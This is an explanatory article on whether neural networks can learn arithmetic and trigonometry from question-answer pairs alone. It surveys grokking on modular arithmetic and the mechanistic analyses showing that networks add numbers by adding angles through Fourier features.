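# Can Language Models Learn Arithmetic and Trigonometry from Questions and Answers Alone?

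## What does it mean to learn mathematics from questions and answers alone?

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Most language models learn mathematics from a mix of textbooks, lecture notes, forum threads, and exercises with answers. Researchers can also train a model on the exercises alone, so that its training data consists of question–answer pairs like "128+367=" and "495". This data contains no domain text, which is writing that explains the subject, such as a definition of addition, an account of carrying, or a proof.

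*Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues, 2019) begins from the observation that people learn mathematics less from experience and evidence than by inferring and using laws, axioms and rules for handling symbols. A network that sees only question-and-answer pairs gets evidence without being given the laws, so training must have produced anything like a law that it ends up with.

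### How a network trains on one sum

A model reads text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed list. A token may be a character, a word or a fragment of a word. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a modern model splitting a name into D/EEP/SEE/K. Two models can therefore receive the same sum in different forms. Llama3-8B has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 1,000 (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, 2024), so it reads "128+367=" as four tokens. The networks that Saxton and colleagues trained read it as eight, because each character is a separate token.

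Language models today are usually transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers and pass these lists through a stack of layers. In these layers, attention moves information between positions, and small sub-networks called MLPs process each position separately. The network's weights are the adjustable numbers that control these steps. In Llama3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues found that a few attention components copy information about the two numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign, where later MLPs raise the score of the right answer.

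In next-token training, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and each training step adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. This reduces the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of that token's probability. If "495" is one token and gets probability 0.5, the loss is 0.69; at probability 0.01, it is 4.6. If the network outputs one character at a time, the losses add up. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 for "4", "9" and "5" give the whole answer a probability of 0.36 and a loss of 1.02. Saxton and colleagues ran 500,000 of these steps, each on 1,024 questions.

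That calculation doesn't include carrying. A network that carries the one gets the same loss on this sum as a network that has memorized the answer, and their losses can differ only on other sums.

Training from scratch starts from random weights, with no earlier training on any text. Pretraining is a first phase of next-token training on a large body of general text, and fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights on a smaller, more specialised set, such as a list of sums. If a fine-tuned model completes "128+367=" correctly, it may have learned addition from the list, or it may have learned addition in pretraining and only the reply format from the list. Training from scratch removes most of this ambiguity, though perhaps not all. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) compared models that started from random weights with models pretrained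 on 18 trillion tokens. They gave both groups the same ready-made token list, which they concede could in theory carry some prior information.

### Four kinds of training under one name

Researchers use "question–answer training" for at least four procedures, and these differ enormously in how much explanation they let in.

The simplest training data has **bare answers**, which give the result and no working. Saxton and colleagues wrote a program that generated two million training questions for each type of problem, with answers of at most 30 characters. For example, the answer to −841880142.544 + 411127 is given only as −841469015.544. For most question types, the program picks the answer first and works backwards to a question. Making the data therefore took mathematical knowledge, but none of that knowledge is written out in the data. The topics came from a school curriculum up to age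 16, excluding geometry because the questions had to be purely textual.

**Worked solutions** show the intermediate steps before the result. Hassid and colleagues describe their mathematics data as about 3.2 million question–answer pairs, and the answers are long pieces of reasoning. Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025), in *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, collected 540,000 problems from an online forum for competition mathematics. They then had two existing models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, write up to 32 solutions per problem, each up to 16,384 tokens long. They discarded solutions that missed the expected answer, which reduced the total from 5.2 million to 3.2 million. About 260,000 of the problems had started as proof exercises, which a language model converted into questions with a definite answer. These had no answer key, so they used the most common answer among the models' attempts. A network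 trained from scratch on this collection has not been trained on textbooks, but the models that wrote the solutions had already learned from an enormous amount of other writing.

A third procedure **rewrites documents as question–answer pairs**. In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) matched web documents to about 18 million question templates based on real users' queries. A model filled in each template and extracted an answer from the document, with at least 80% of the answer required to be excerpted text. This produced over a billion pairs, and they pretrained a model from scratch on such pairs alone. All the training data was therefore in question-and-answer form, though its content still came largely from the documents.

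In the last case, the answer serves **only as a reward**. The model writes its own attempt, a checker compares the final result with the answer key, and training makes successful attempts more probable. Hassid and colleagues argue that this requires pretraining, because the model must already produce some correct solutions before training can reward any. This obstacle looks surmountable for a small sum, since randomly guessing three digits gives 495 once in a thousand tries. Random guessing is far less likely to produce the page of correct steps that a competition problem can take.

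A single trigonometry exercise makes the differences plain. The question is "Find sin 75° exactly", and the answer is (√6 + √2)/4.

| Kind of training | What the network receives | Domain text it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answers | The question and "(√6 + √2)/4" | None, apart from the notation |
| Worked solutions | "75° = 45° + 30°, and sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b, so…", then the result | The addition formula in general form and the exact values for 30° and 45°, usually without a reason why the formula holds |
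| Rewritten documents | "How do I find the sine of 75°?" and a passage from a trigonometry page | Whatever the passage held, possibly the definition of sine and a proof |
| Reward only | The question, and a mark of right or wrong for each attempt | None at this stage; the formulas in the attempts come from earlier training |

Worked solutions are hard to classify because they can state the theorems they use. If a network trains on thousands of solutions that cite the addition formula, that theorem appears thousands of times in its training data, though never in a lesson. Success after such training is good evidence that a model can learn without expository prose, but weak evidence that it could find the formula from values of the sine. Testing the second claim requires training on answers without worked steps.

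### Memorisation, generalisation and what lies between

Memorisation means answering training questions correctly in a way that does not help with unseen ones. Generalisation means correctly answering questions that were not in the training data. Researchers measure it on held-out questions, which they keep back for testing.

How well a model appears to generalise depends on which questions researchers hold back from training. Saxton and colleagues used two test sets. One covered the same range of difficulty as the training data, and at most about 2% of its questions were likely to have appeared in training. The other went beyond that range, with larger numbers, longer sums or more deeply nested functions. Their transformer averaged 76% accuracy on the first set and 50% on the second.

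A model may also learn heuristics, partial rules that give the right answer for some inputs and not for others. For 128+367, the last digits, 8 and 7, show that the answer ends in 5, and rounding to 130 and 370 puts it near 500. Neither rule is a method of addition, but together they leave very few candidates. Nikankin and colleagues found heuristics of this kind in four pretrained models. For 226−68, one neuron in Llama3-8B becomes active when the result is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, and their combined effect gives 158 the highest score. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to recognisable patterns like these, and concluded that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised sums. All four models had learned from general text, so the finding doesn't settle what a model would learn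 from question-answer pairs alone, but it does show that understanding and memorising are not the only possibilities.

The networks that Saxton and colleagues trained on bare answers also seemed to fall between memorising answers and learning general rules. Their transformer scored 90% or more on adding and subtracting several numbers, and on multiplying and dividing them, but only around 50% on problems that mixed all four operations with brackets and required it to compute intermediate values. Saxton and colleagues suspected "relatively shallow tricks". The networks could also add seven large, irregular numbers but gave 6 for 1+1+1+1+1+1+1. Neither a stored list of answers nor a general rule for addition would explain both results. Held-out accuracy alone often cannot separate these possibilities, so researchers have devised more specific tests for memorisation.

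### Three claims that the question can mean

The modest claim is that a model can correctly answer new questions of the same kind it trained on, such as sums it has not seen. Questions held out of training test this directly.

A stronger claim is that the network internally represents the structure behind the answers. For addition, it might represent a quantity that serves as the carry. For the sine, it might represent angles 360° apart as the same angle. Correct answers cannot establish this claim, because a good enough set of heuristics would also produce them. Testing it requires examining the network's internal computations.

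The most demanding claim is that a model can state the structure, or use it on a different task. The best evidence is in *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024), which describes fine-tuning GPT-3.5, a pretrained OpenAI model, to predict the outputs of 19 simple functions, such as x + 14 and x/3 rounded down. Each function had a meaningless six-letter name, and the training data never included a definition. After training, the model could write a correct definition for most of the simple functions when given their names, and it could also work backwards from output to input. It did worse on more complicated functions, and on composing two functions it beat the baseline by only 6%. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model used knowledge from pretraining to do the inversions, and it presumably needed that knowledge to write definitions too. A network trained from scratch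 with only digits and signs in its vocabulary has no words for stating a rule.

For such a network, the demanding claim can only be about using what it has learned, and the results on that are discouraging. When Hassid and colleagues gave programming problems to models trained on worked mathematics solutions, none solved more than 0.4% on a single attempt. Pretraining made almost no difference. Format may explain some of the low scores, since these models had practised ending their answers with a boxed number and the test required a program that runs.

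Small networks trained from scratch are well suited to testing the first two of the three claims, because researchers control every training example and can examine the trained network's internal workings. Support for the third claim, however, comes mainly from models that had already been trained on a large amount of text.

### Lawful answers and arbitrary facts

A model might be able to learn mathematics from questions and answers alone because mathematical facts follow rules, which is not true of the facts in every subject. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) distinguishes systematic facts from arbitrary ones. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is systematic, because a model can learn the rule from other comparisons and apply it to this one. An example of an arbitrary fact is what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday, which a model can't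 work out from what other people ate.

Kalai and colleagues (2025) make the second category exact. Facts are arbitrary if the correct answer to each question is an independent, uniformly random choice from the possible answers. Birthdays come close. Knowing a million of them leaves the next at one chance in 365, so a model that must name a date will usually be wrong. The authors prove a lower limit on the errors. Let s be the share of the N training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. For birthdays, with probability at least 99%,

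error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where δ measures miscalibration, roughly the gap between how probable the model makes its favoured responses and how often they really occur. With 100 million examples, a fifth of them one-off birthdays, and δ near zero, the limit comes to about 18%. The bound holds for any learning algorithm, and later training that teaches the model to abstain escapes it only by making δ large. In their later paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, set such facts against learnable patterns like spelling and grammar, where error rates are low.

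Addition is at the other extreme. There are a million ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999, and the hundred single-digit sums plus the rule for carrying determine all their totals. In trigonometry, the sines and cosines of 30° and 45° determine the sine of 75°. A learner could in principle recover a subject like this from some of its answers, but not its vocabulary. The name "sine" and the division of a turn into 360 degrees are conventions, as arbitrary as a birthday. Bare answers show how the symbols behave but don't connect them to a triangle.

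Arithmetic follows rules, which removes one obstacle to learning it from examples, but others remain. Counting the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" also follows a rule, yet Kalai and colleagues (2025) report that DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 instead of 1 in all ten trials. A related model that spells the word out first answers correctly, and the researchers attribute part of the error to tokens that hide the individual letters. Training examples also don't logically determine the answers they leave out. A table of sums that is correct everywhere except for 128+367=12 agrees with any training set that omits that sum. A learner can infer 495 from the other answers only if it favours the simpler rule, and the training loss doesn't require that preference. Some small networks do learn the rule, occasionally long after they have fitted every training pair, a delay researchers call grokking.

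## Can a network work out an operation from part of its answer table?

In the experiment that gave grokking its name, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022, *Grokking*) trained small transformers from scratch on questions and answers written as bare equations of the form a∘b=c, where ∘ stands for an operation on two inputs. Most of the operations were arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around at 97 as hours do at 12, so 60 + 50 = 13. Each input has 97 possible values, so an operation's complete answer table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries. The researchers trained each network on a random share of the table and tested it on the rest.

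Each number was a single arbitrary token, so there were no digits to line up or carry. The tokens for 60 and 61 were no more alike than those for 60 and 3. The network wasn't given a definition of the operation either. It could learn about 60 only from the equations containing that token, a task the researchers compare to solving a Sudoku.

Each network had two layers and a width of 128, meaning it represented each token as a list of 128 numbers. Excluding the weights that store the tokens' starting lists, it had about 400,000 weights, or more than 40 for every entry in the table. This gave the networks ample capacity for memorisation, and they could even fit wrong answers that the researchers had planted in the training data.

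### A late jump to perfect accuracy

For many operations, the networks filled in the missing entries perfectly, but sometimes only after very long training. One network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97, where x/y means the number you multiply by y to get x. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. The network answered nearly all its training questions correctly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on held-out questions stayed near the 1% expected from guessing until around step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. Between about step 100 and step 100,000, its loss on held-out questions rose, meaning that it assigned less and less probability to the right answers.

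Anyone watching those numbers would normally have stopped the run early. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines 'Grok' Data?* (2024), the OpenAI researchers found the effect when they accidentally left networks training for much longer than usual.

The division run is an extreme case, though. Power and colleagues had turned off weight decay, the rule that steadily shrinks a network's weights towards zero, to emphasise how late improvement can begin. They found that long delays were typical only when the share of the table used for training was close to the smallest that worked. With a larger share, accuracy on training and held-out questions rose more nearly together. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, trained a similar network with weight decay on half of the addition table, and held-out accuracy reached 90% after only about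 2,900 steps. With much smaller weight updates, weaker weight decay and a third layer, grokking took about 570,000 steps. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes eliminating the delay by restricting the network to suit the symmetries of modular addition. The length of the delay thus depends heavily on the training set-up. It matters less to whether answers alone are enough than the network eventually getting the held-out answers right.

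### How much of the table is enough

Power and colleagues measured how missing answers affect training time, using an operation on permutations. There are 120 ways to reorder five objects, and doing one reordering after another gives a third, so the table has 14,400 entries. When the training share was around 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the data raised the median training time needed to work out the missing answers by 40–50%. If that 1% means one percentage point of the table, or 144 equations, then going from 30% to 25% makes training five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training questions hardly changed. Within this range, extra training could make up for missing answers.

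On the same task, networks trained with weight decay needed less than half as many examples as networks trained with most of the other changes the researchers tried, such as adding noise to the weights. Some networks generalised without weight decay when they were trained on a large enough share of the table.

The required share also depends on the operation. Symmetric operations, where swapping x and y leaves the answer unchanged, tended to need less data than similar asymmetric ones. The researchers suspect that this is partly because transformers can easily learn to ignore the order of their inputs. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) found that the required share falls as the modulus grows. One reason may be that each symbol appears in more equations in a larger table, so the same share gives more evidence about each symbol.

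### Why multiplication looks like addition

Since the symbols are arbitrary, two operations are the same task for the network if their tables differ only in the names of the entries. Power and colleagues point out that this is true of multiplication of nonzero numbers modulo a prime p and addition modulo p − 1.

This is because every prime has a primitive root, a number whose powers run through all the nonzero values. For 7, one primitive root is 3. Its powers, starting from 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, then 1 again. Multiplying two powers adds their exponents, so 6 × 4 = 3³ × 3⁴ = 3⁷ = 3¹ = 3. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025) uses multiplication modulo 7 and addition modulo 6 as its example. The table below lists the numbers in order of their exponents, which are in brackets.

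| × | 1 (0) | 3 (1) | 2 (2) | 6 (3) | 4 (4) | 5 (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 (0)** | 1 (0) | 3 (1) | 2 (2) | 6 (3) | 4 (4) | 5 (5) |
| **3 (1)** | 3 (1) | 2 (2) | 6 (3) | 4 (4) | 5 (5) | 1 (0) |
| **2 (2)** | 2 (2) | 6 (3) | 4 (4) | 5 (5) | 1 (0) | 3 (1) |
| **6 (3)** | 6 (3) | 4 (4) | 5 (5) | 1 (0) | 3 (1) | 2 (2) |
| **4 (4)** | 4 (4) | 5 (5) | 1 (0) | 3 (1) | 2 (2) | 6 (3) |
| **5 (5)** | 5 (5) | 1 (0) | 3 (1) | 2 (2) | 6 (3) | 4 (4) |

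The numbers outside the brackets form the multiplication table modulo 7, and the numbers inside form the addition table modulo 6. A network that receives only arbitrary symbols cannot distinguish the two tables. The same argument applies to division and subtraction, and in the 2022 experiments these two operations required about the same amount of data. In *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026), a network trained on 30% of the multiplication table modulo 113 reached 100% accuracy on the rest. It represented numbers internally by their exponents.

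Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, tested the idea more directly by shuffling the rows, columns and symbols of the addition table modulo 97. Written as a polynomial, one shuffled table has 9,118 terms, so it looks nothing like addition. All 30 networks trained on shuffled tables still generalised, with a median held-out accuracy of 100%. The controls were random tables that, like the addition table, contain each symbol exactly once in every row and column. All 24 networks trained on these tables fitted their training entries but got less than 0.14% of the held-out entries right. This is worse than guessing, because the networks could give symbols that already appeared in the same row or column, which is always wrong.

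Gu and colleagues also prove that, as random tables of this kind grow, the chance that any learner reaches a fixed accuracy from a fixed share of the entries shrinks to zero. So a network can fill in a table's missing entries without knowing what the symbols mean, but only if the table is regular enough for the visible entries to constrain the missing ones.

### Operations that networks only memorise

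Networks can fail to learn an operation even when its formula is short. Power and colleagues single out x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 as an example. Their networks did not generalise within 100,000 steps, even when trained on 95% of the table, which left only about 470 entries to fill in. The researchers concluded that the networks had just memorised the training data, which was effectively random to them.

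More training may fix some failures, but it didn't fix the failure on x³ + xy² + y. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers for up to 300,000 steps, and these also failed on that expression. The transformers did generalise on x² + xy + y², but only with 80% of the table, whereas 30% was enough for (x + y)², which differs only in having 2xy instead of xy when expanded.

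In *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, Doshi, He and colleagues (2024) hypothesize that networks can learn a polynomial if it has the form h(g₁(x) + g₂(y)). To compute such an operation, one relabels x and y separately, adds the new labels, and relabels the sum. Multiplication of nonzero numbers has this form, with exponents as the new labels, and so does (x + y)², where the last step is squaring. The researchers trained simple, attention-free networks on half of the table for several polynomials of this form, and then for slightly altered versions that no longer had it. The networks got all the training entries right in every case.

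| Polynomial modulo 97 | Held-out accuracy | Change | Held-out accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4x + y²)³ | 100% | add xy | 2.3% |
| (2x + 3y)⁴ | 100% | subtract x² | 3.9% |
| (5x³ + 2y⁴)² | 100% | subtract y | 72.3% |

The 72% accuracy means the boundary isn't perfectly sharp, although the same change modulo 23 cut accuracy to 2.6%. Furuta succeeded with x² + xy + y² at 80% of the table, and networks in the 2022 experiments generalised on an operation that divides when y is odd and subtracts when y is even. Both operations also fall outside the proposed form, which therefore seems to describe the operations that networks learn easily, not all those they can learn. Doshi and colleagues have experimental support for the hypothesis but no proof. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) proves the negative half for one specially designed network,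 but that network can't represent even plain multiplication, so the proof doesn't carry over directly to ordinary networks.

Neural networks can compute at least some of the difficult polynomials. Doshi and colleagues set the weights by hand to build networks that gave correct answers across the whole table for six polynomials that ordinary training fails on. Their design uses a separate small network for each term and another to add the results. The difficulty is getting ordinary training to find such a solution from examples.

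### New functions from a few examples

In the experiments so far, each network learned one operation and was tested on missing entries from the same table. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) asked in *Learning to grok* whether a model trained on many operations could work out a new one. They used the 841 functions of the form ax + by modulo 29, one for each choice of a and b. The model received a sequence of up to 32 examples, each giving x, y and the answer, and had to infer the function without being given a or b.

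Models trained on only a few functions solved only those functions. Once training included about 256 functions, a six-layer model could also solve functions it had not been trained on, including for pairs of x and y absent from its training data.

The researchers identified two methods behind this. Suppose the hidden function is 3x + 5y, and the sequence shows that (1, 2) gives 13 and (2, 1) gives 11. The first method works only when the new pair is a multiple of an earlier one. The pair (2, 4) is twice (1, 2), so its answer is twice 13, or 26. The second method combines examples. The pair (4, 5) is 2 × (1, 2) + (2, 1), so its answer is 2 × 13 + 11 = 37, which is 8 modulo 29. Neither method requires finding a and b. Two-layer models, the smallest that handled new functions, mostly used the first method. Four-layer models switched to the second when they had more examples, and became nearly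 perfect.

These results required careful training. The researchers chose related functions in groups of four and gave every function equal space in each batch of training data, using the same x and y values throughout. They could not get the model to train without arranging the batches this way. In one six-layer case, the model became able to solve new functions but lost that ability as training continued, so they had to stop early to preserve it. The model was given no explanation of the functions, but the selection and arrangement of its examples helped it a good deal.

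The symbols in that experiment kept their meanings from one sequence to the next. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) reassigned the symbols at random in every sequence, so the same token could stand for different elements of a table in different sequences. Their tables came from groups, which are operations that obey a few of the same laws as addition. The model reached near-perfect accuracy on groups of eight elements that were not in its training data, even when it could not copy the answer from earlier in the sequence. Its accuracy collapsed on tables that need not obey any laws, much as networks failed on the random tables that Gu and colleagues used. In both experiments, networks reused what they had learned without any pretraining on text, but only on new members of a narrow family.

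### Powers of numbers up to a million

Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025), in *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, trained a model to compute aᵇ modulo c, with a and b up to a million and c up to 100, which allows far too many questions for a complete table. The model received numbers in base 1000, so 750178 became the two tokens 750 and 178. The program generated new samples throughout training, 300,000 at a time, so the model had no fixed list to memorise first. Sudden improvements in this experiment therefore resemble grokking but are not the delayed generalisation that Power and colleagues observed.

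The model scored 13% on the test when the researchers drew a and b for its training examples evenly from the whole range, and 80% when they drew small numbers much more often. They drew the test numbers evenly in both cases. They attribute the low score to an imbalance in the training answers, since drawing a and b evenly produced far more small answers than large ones.

The model learned different moduli at different times. After about 1,725 rounds of 300,000 samples, its accuracy for the multiples of 23 up to 100 (23, 46, 69 and 92) rose from 20% to 100% within 25 rounds. Africa and colleagues take the joint jump as a sign that the model had learned something mathematically meaningful, and the arithmetic makes this plausible. A remainder modulo 46 follows from the remainder modulo 23 and whether the number is odd or even. The model had already learned modulus 2 in its first 100 rounds,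 so once it learned 23, it would have had little more to learn for 46. But they found no clear grouping of the multiples of 23 in the model's representations of numbers, so how it computes these powers remains unknown.

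## What does a network compute once it has learned modular addition?

Researchers have worked out how some small networks fill in the missing entries of a modular addition table. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analysed a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the table, or about 3,800 of its 12,769 entries. The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles using the addition formulas of school trigonometry, although nobody gave it a definition of an angle, a sine or a cosine.

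The network takes three tokens as input (a, b and an equals sign) and gives each of the 113 possible answers a score. It predicts the answer with the highest score. The network showed grokking, getting the held-out entries right only after around 10,000 passes through the training data.

### Adding numbers by adding angles

Numbers modulo p fit on a circle, because counting past p − 1 leads back to 0. If they are spaced like the hours on a clock, each number sits 360°/p further round than the one before. The numbers can also go round in larger steps of k × 360°/p, where the whole number k is the frequency. In radians, where a full turn is 2π, the number a sits at the angle wa, with w = 2πk/p.

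The network represents this angle by its cosine and sine. Both are part of the list of numbers that it stores for each token, so it looks them up and doesn't calculate them. Researchers call sines and cosines of several frequencies, used like this, Fourier features. The attention and MLP layers then combine the features of a and b according to two identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

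sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output weights use a third identity to score each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer, because a + b − c is then 0 or a multiple of p and the angle is a whole number of turns. The network therefore needs no separate step to wrap around at p. Finally, it adds the scores from several frequencies.

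For example, 7 + 8 modulo 12 is 3. With k = 1, each step is 30°, so 7 sits at 210° and 8 at 240°. Their cosines are −0.87 and −0.5, and their sines are −0.5 and −0.87. The first two identities give a cosine of 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and a sine of 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. These are the cosine and sine of 90°, where 3 sits, so 3 scores 1. But 4 is 30° further round, so it scores cos 30° = 0.87, only 0.13 less than the correct answer.

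With k = 5, each step is 150°, so 7 is at 330° and 8 is at 120°. Their sum is again 90° after subtracting a full turn. The answer 3 is still at 90°, but 4 has moved to 240° and scores −0.87. Adding the scores from the two frequencies gives 3 a total of 2 and 4 a total of 0.

| Candidate answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
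| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 or 11 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 or 10 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are now 1 and 5. Adding k = 3 would lower both their scores to 0 and raise the right answer's score to 3.

The problem is worse modulo 113, because at any single frequency some wrong answer is only 3.2° from the right one and scores 0.998. At frequency 14, that wrong answer is 8 places from the right one, but at frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the answer 8 places away would score about 1.4.

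### Evidence that the network works this way

The identities require products such as cos(wa) cos(wb), but a network mostly adds up inputs with fixed weights. Attention can compute products because it multiplies the information it copies from each position by a strength that depends on the tokens. This network has four attention heads, which apply this mechanism in parallel. Nanda and colleagues found that the strength in each head varied with a and b as a wave of a single frequency. Two heads produced products of sines and cosines, and the other two mainly amplified the features. Of the 512 neurons in the MLP, 433 each closely followed a simple combination of such products at a single frequency.

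The stored lists for the tokens could have contained waves of 56 different frequencies, but only six were noticeably strong, and later parts of the network used five of them. A sum of five cosine terms, one for each of these five frequencies and each with one adjustable weight, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's 113 × 113 × 113 output scores (about 1.4 million). When the researchers replaced the real scores with this formula, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the 5% that the formula missed was doing slight harm.

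A good fit doesn't prove that the network depends on these waves, so the researchers tested this with ablation, which means removing part of a network's computation and measuring the effect. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, while removing any other frequency did not increase it. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. The researchers also ran ablations one stage earlier, on the output of the MLP neurons. Keeping only ten components, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, halved the loss. Removing only those ten gave a loss of 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

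The researchers also used ablation to follow the algorithm's development during training. They calculated a restricted loss with only the five frequencies kept in the scores, and an excluded loss on the training questions with those frequencies removed. The excluded loss should stay low while the network relies on memorisation and rise once it relies on the Fourier algorithm.

For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the excluded loss fell along with the training loss, as expected if the network was memorising. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, although the ordinary training and test losses hardly changed. The sudden improvement on held-out questions came between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost what remained of its memorised solution. The algorithm had therefore been forming for thousands of passes before test accuracy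 improved.

These measures describe the change well, but they don't forecast it. The researchers had to analyse the finished network to learn which five frequencies to track earlier in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, describes this as the usual procedure for such measures and grokking as the case where researchers have demonstrated the approach most completely. Nanda and colleagues mention a version that doesn't require this analysis because it checks all 56 frequencies, but they still could not predict when grokking would happen.

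Four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights used the same algorithm with other frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. This variation makes sense because no frequency fits the addition table better than another. When p is prime, multiplying every number by the same nonzero k modulo p gives the same table with its rows and columns reordered.

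Nanda and colleagues also varied the modulus, the number of layers and the share of the table used for training. They concluded that every network that generalised after training with weight decay had learned some version of the algorithm. But the fit was sometimes much looser. For one network trained on 80% of the table, cosines at its two main frequencies accounted for only 64% of the variation in the scores.

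The results support the claim that networks like these can learn to represent the structure behind the answers when trained on answers alone. The networks represent the circular structure of modular addition, for which sines and cosines are a convenient tool. It is less clear whether this amounts to knowing trigonometry, since each network stores sine and cosine values only for its own p angles.

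### The Clock and the Pizza

A small change to the network can lead to a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59. In some networks, they fixed attention to always give both numbers the same weight, which removed the easiest way to form products. These networks still learned the addition table and placed the numbers on circles, but they didn't use the method Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm.

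The alternative, the Pizza algorithm, uses the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. On a clock face, 7 + 8 makes 3. The two numbers sit at 210° and 240°, so their midpoint lies in the direction of 225°. 1 + 2 also makes 3, and its midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 45°. All pairs that add up to 3 have their midpoints on this one line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. The network only has to find the line nearest to the midpoint. It doesn't matter which side of the centre the midpoint falls on, so the calculation needs absolute values, which an MLP can compute easily, instead of products. The regions nearest to each line look like slices of pizza.

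This method has a weakness that the Clock lacks. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both midpoints are at the centre, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. The formula for the score contains the problem as an extra factor:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The factor on the left is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite, so the network has to rely on other frequencies, at which a and b are not opposite.

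Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the algorithms apart. In the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores that each circle produced, and the Clock formula for about 75%. When they kept only one circle, the network's accuracy dropped to 33%, and its errors occurred at the differences between a and b where the Pizza formula predicts them. With three circles, accuracy was 91%. A network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three circles, and its accuracy didn't depend on the difference between a and b.

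The researchers then trained networks that blended fixed and ordinary attention in different proportions. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the learned algorithm switched sharply from the Pizza to the Clock. In wider networks the switch came at a higher share, perhaps because extra width helps the MLP more than it helps attention. Some networks seem to have used both algorithms, on different circles.

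Many of the trained networks fitted neither description. By a strict measure of how closely the stored lists follow pure waves, only 34% of one-layer networks were circular, as were between 6% and 12% of networks with two to four layers. Some of the others were probably imperfect circles, but some arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve and still answered every held-out question correctly. Zhong and colleagues did not establish how these networks work. The Fourier algorithm is therefore the best understood way for a network to learn modular addition, but not the only one.

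### Multiplication as addition of exponents

Multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime amounts to adding their exponents, so we might expect a network to use the same algorithm for both operations. Earlier analyses seemed to contradict this. For example, Furuta and colleagues reported that networks trained on multiplication used all frequencies, without the few clear peaks that appear for addition.

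Nguyen traced the discrepancy to the order in which researchers had listed the numbers. A wave that rises and falls smoothly as the exponent increases looks like noise when the numbers are in their usual order. In the earlier example of 6 × 4 modulo 7, the exponents 3 and 4 sit at 180° and 240° on a circle with six steps. These angles add up to 420°, which is the same position as 60°. That is the position of exponent 1, which corresponds to the answer, 3.

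Nguyen's network for multiplication modulo 113 had the same design and training settings as the one Nanda and colleagues analysed. With the numbers in their usual order, the strength of the stored waves was spread almost evenly over all frequencies, and none of the 512 MLP neurons had more than 85% of its activity at a single frequency. When the numbers were ordered by exponent, there were four main frequencies, 2, 8, 47 and 56, and 496 neurons exceeded 85%. At frequency 56, each of the circle's 112 steps is half a turn, so a number's position shows only whether its exponent is even, which is equivalent to whether the number is a square modulo 113.

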